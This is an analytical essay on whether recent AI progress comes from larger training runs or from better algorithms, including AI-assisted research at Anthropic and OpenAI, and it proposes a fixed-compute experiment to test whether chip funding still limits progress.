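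Other evidence fits this. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. Kaplan notes that loss does not reflect that stage of training at all.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress does not appear in loss, using 19 downloadable reasoning models. Among models with equal loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year with newer releases. The best scores among downloadable reasoning models rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (35 to 75 per cent) did not appear in loss. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. That makes Ord's worry about code less serious, although the 19 models did not include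 any of OpenAI's unpublished ones.

The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI as a whole is improving. It could still matter for funding if the pretraining improvement came from research that needed few extra chips.

### More compute, or better research?

Larger training runs are one possible cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, in similar terms. By then OpenAI had far more chips than its earlier runs had used, so it could do several larger runs in quick succession. This explanation doesn't require AI to have discovered anything, and gw calls it the explanation that others have to beat.

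It explains the timing well without requiring a sudden rise in spending. Anthropic's pretraining run for Mythos used about 33 megawatt-years. A run ten times larger would take about 17 per cent of a 2-gigawatt fleet's annual capacity, or 7 per cent of a 5-gigawatt fleet's. A laboratory can therefore enlarge its runs much faster than its fleet, using chips that investors have already paid for. Progress then grows faster than spending until the runs take up a large part of the fleet.

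AI could also have found some of the better algorithms, or helped people find them sooner. Anthropic has published the most detailed estimate of how much research AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type of task. A separate Claude grader then rated each type on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

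By this measure Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent, and did none of the work entirely on its own. An obvious weakness of the measure is that Claude rated its own contribution. The percentage also doesn't translate directly into speed. If the tasks that Claude led had taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, people could do everything else about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining tasks would add to that. In August Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

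AI probably didn't start OpenAI's acceleration. The acceleration began in February, and the research behind a model released that month was finished earlier. If OpenAI's level of automation was anywhere near Anthropic's, AI was leading almost none of its research at the time. AI might have contributed more to the models of late 2026. But Pachocki wrote in November that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come "as soon as 2027", which suggests he didn't think AI had already produced one.

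### A twofold speed-up at Anthropic

Better evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR found a twofold speed-up that it guessed was mostly due to AI. Davidson points out in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that training compute did not start growing faster at the same time. AI labour therefore seems to have produced extra progress without faster growth in compute.

Davidson thinks this evidence counts against only the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, and doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that they cap progress at several times today's pace. He calls the evidence a moderate update toward an explosion, and says one still may or may not happen.

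Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and what METR saw often had several plausible interpretations.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival interpretation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores showed a similar speedup in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the first speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. If agents had caused the second, the leading models should by now be improving at four times the original rate, but each company's progress has sped up only once. Anthropic may just have adopted the same training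 method later.

Davidson's answer to such doubts is that if AI did not supply the extra research effort, and hiring and growth in experiment compute did not speed up either, then ordinary effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would mean higher returns to research, r, which would also make an explosion more likely. This answer is weaker if the progress came from a single new training method, because a method like reinforcement learning at scale can double a laboratory's pace when it is introduced without showing how often such methods will be found.

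### Algorithms that need scale

An intelligence explosion on fixed chips also depends on whether new algorithms work at the scale a laboratory already has. Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and searched the literature for the effects of others. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain.

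They then trained models of different sizes. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, gained a larger advantage over the older LSTM design as training compute grew. The switch to transformers explained most of the missing efficiency. It helped small models far less, so anyone who had kept training small models throughout those years would have seen much slower progress.

Suppose a new design needs half as much compute as the old one at today's scale, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. A laboratory that makes its runs a hundred times larger gets an eightfold gain from the design, while one that cannot enlarge its runs gets only a twofold gain, however many AI researchers it employs. The second laboratory may even miss the design if its trials are too small to show the benefit. Estimates of r from years of rapid scaling would then be too high for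 a fixed fleet. Davidson and Houlden partly allow for this by lowering their estimate from 3 to 1.7 to account for the easy gains that larger hardware makes available.

The finding is a serious problem for an explosion on fixed hardware, but perhaps not an immediate one. Since pretraining runs use so little of a large fleet, a lab could still make them ten or more times larger after its funding stopped. Many of the other innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested worked about equally well at every scale. The transformer was also an unusually large discovery, and the period they studied ended in 2023. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident.

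Scale may also explain part of OpenAI's record. If some of its research during the stall helped only in larger runs, the benefits would have appeared all at once when those runs became possible. Nobody could then divide the fall in loss neatly between compute and ideas.

### A test at constant compute

Raschka asks for a version of OpenAI's chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of the date. That chart would show whether newer models reach a lower loss with the same compute, which would largely separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

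Public versions of this comparison disagree widely. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the least compute any model has needed to reach a given capability score falls 16- to 60-fold a year. The usual estimate is three- or fourfold. Part of the difference may come from later developers copying methods that the leaders had to find first.

In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on a fixed set of eight chips. The Decoder reports that contestants have made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that AI agents have made only small contributions. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. The contest shows that people can find large gains on fixed hardware, but its model is far too small to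 show gains that appear only at larger scale.

A leading laboratory could run a much better test. Every three months, it would use its best current methods to train new models with a few amounts of compute, some small and one as large as a recent pretraining run, keeping these amounts the same each time. It would measure each model's loss on fixed datasets of several kinds. Because loss doesn't capture about half of recent progress, it would also give each model a fixed amount of reinforcement learning and test its capability. If the large models improved much faster than the small ones, the gains would depend on scale.

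The differences would be small but probably measurable, though OpenAI would need a larger sample of text than it used for its published record. On the scaling curve used above, a model that starts at a loss of 0.76 would see its loss fall by about 0.04 in a year if algorithms became three times as efficient, and by about 0.07 if nine times as efficient.

Holding the training runs constant is still not enough, because a growing fleet lets a laboratory run more of the experiments that find better methods. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fleets both more than doubled in 2026, so investors could not tell even from a perfect chart of loss against training compute whether progress still depended on their money. The laboratory would have to give one research group a fixed set of chips for a year, covering its experiments and AI researchers as well as its training runs, and keep the group from using methods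 found elsewhere in the company. If that group's models kept improving at an accelerating rate, software progress would no longer depend on new chips. If they improved quickly for a few months and then slowed while groups with more chips kept improving quickly, funding for chips would still limit progress.
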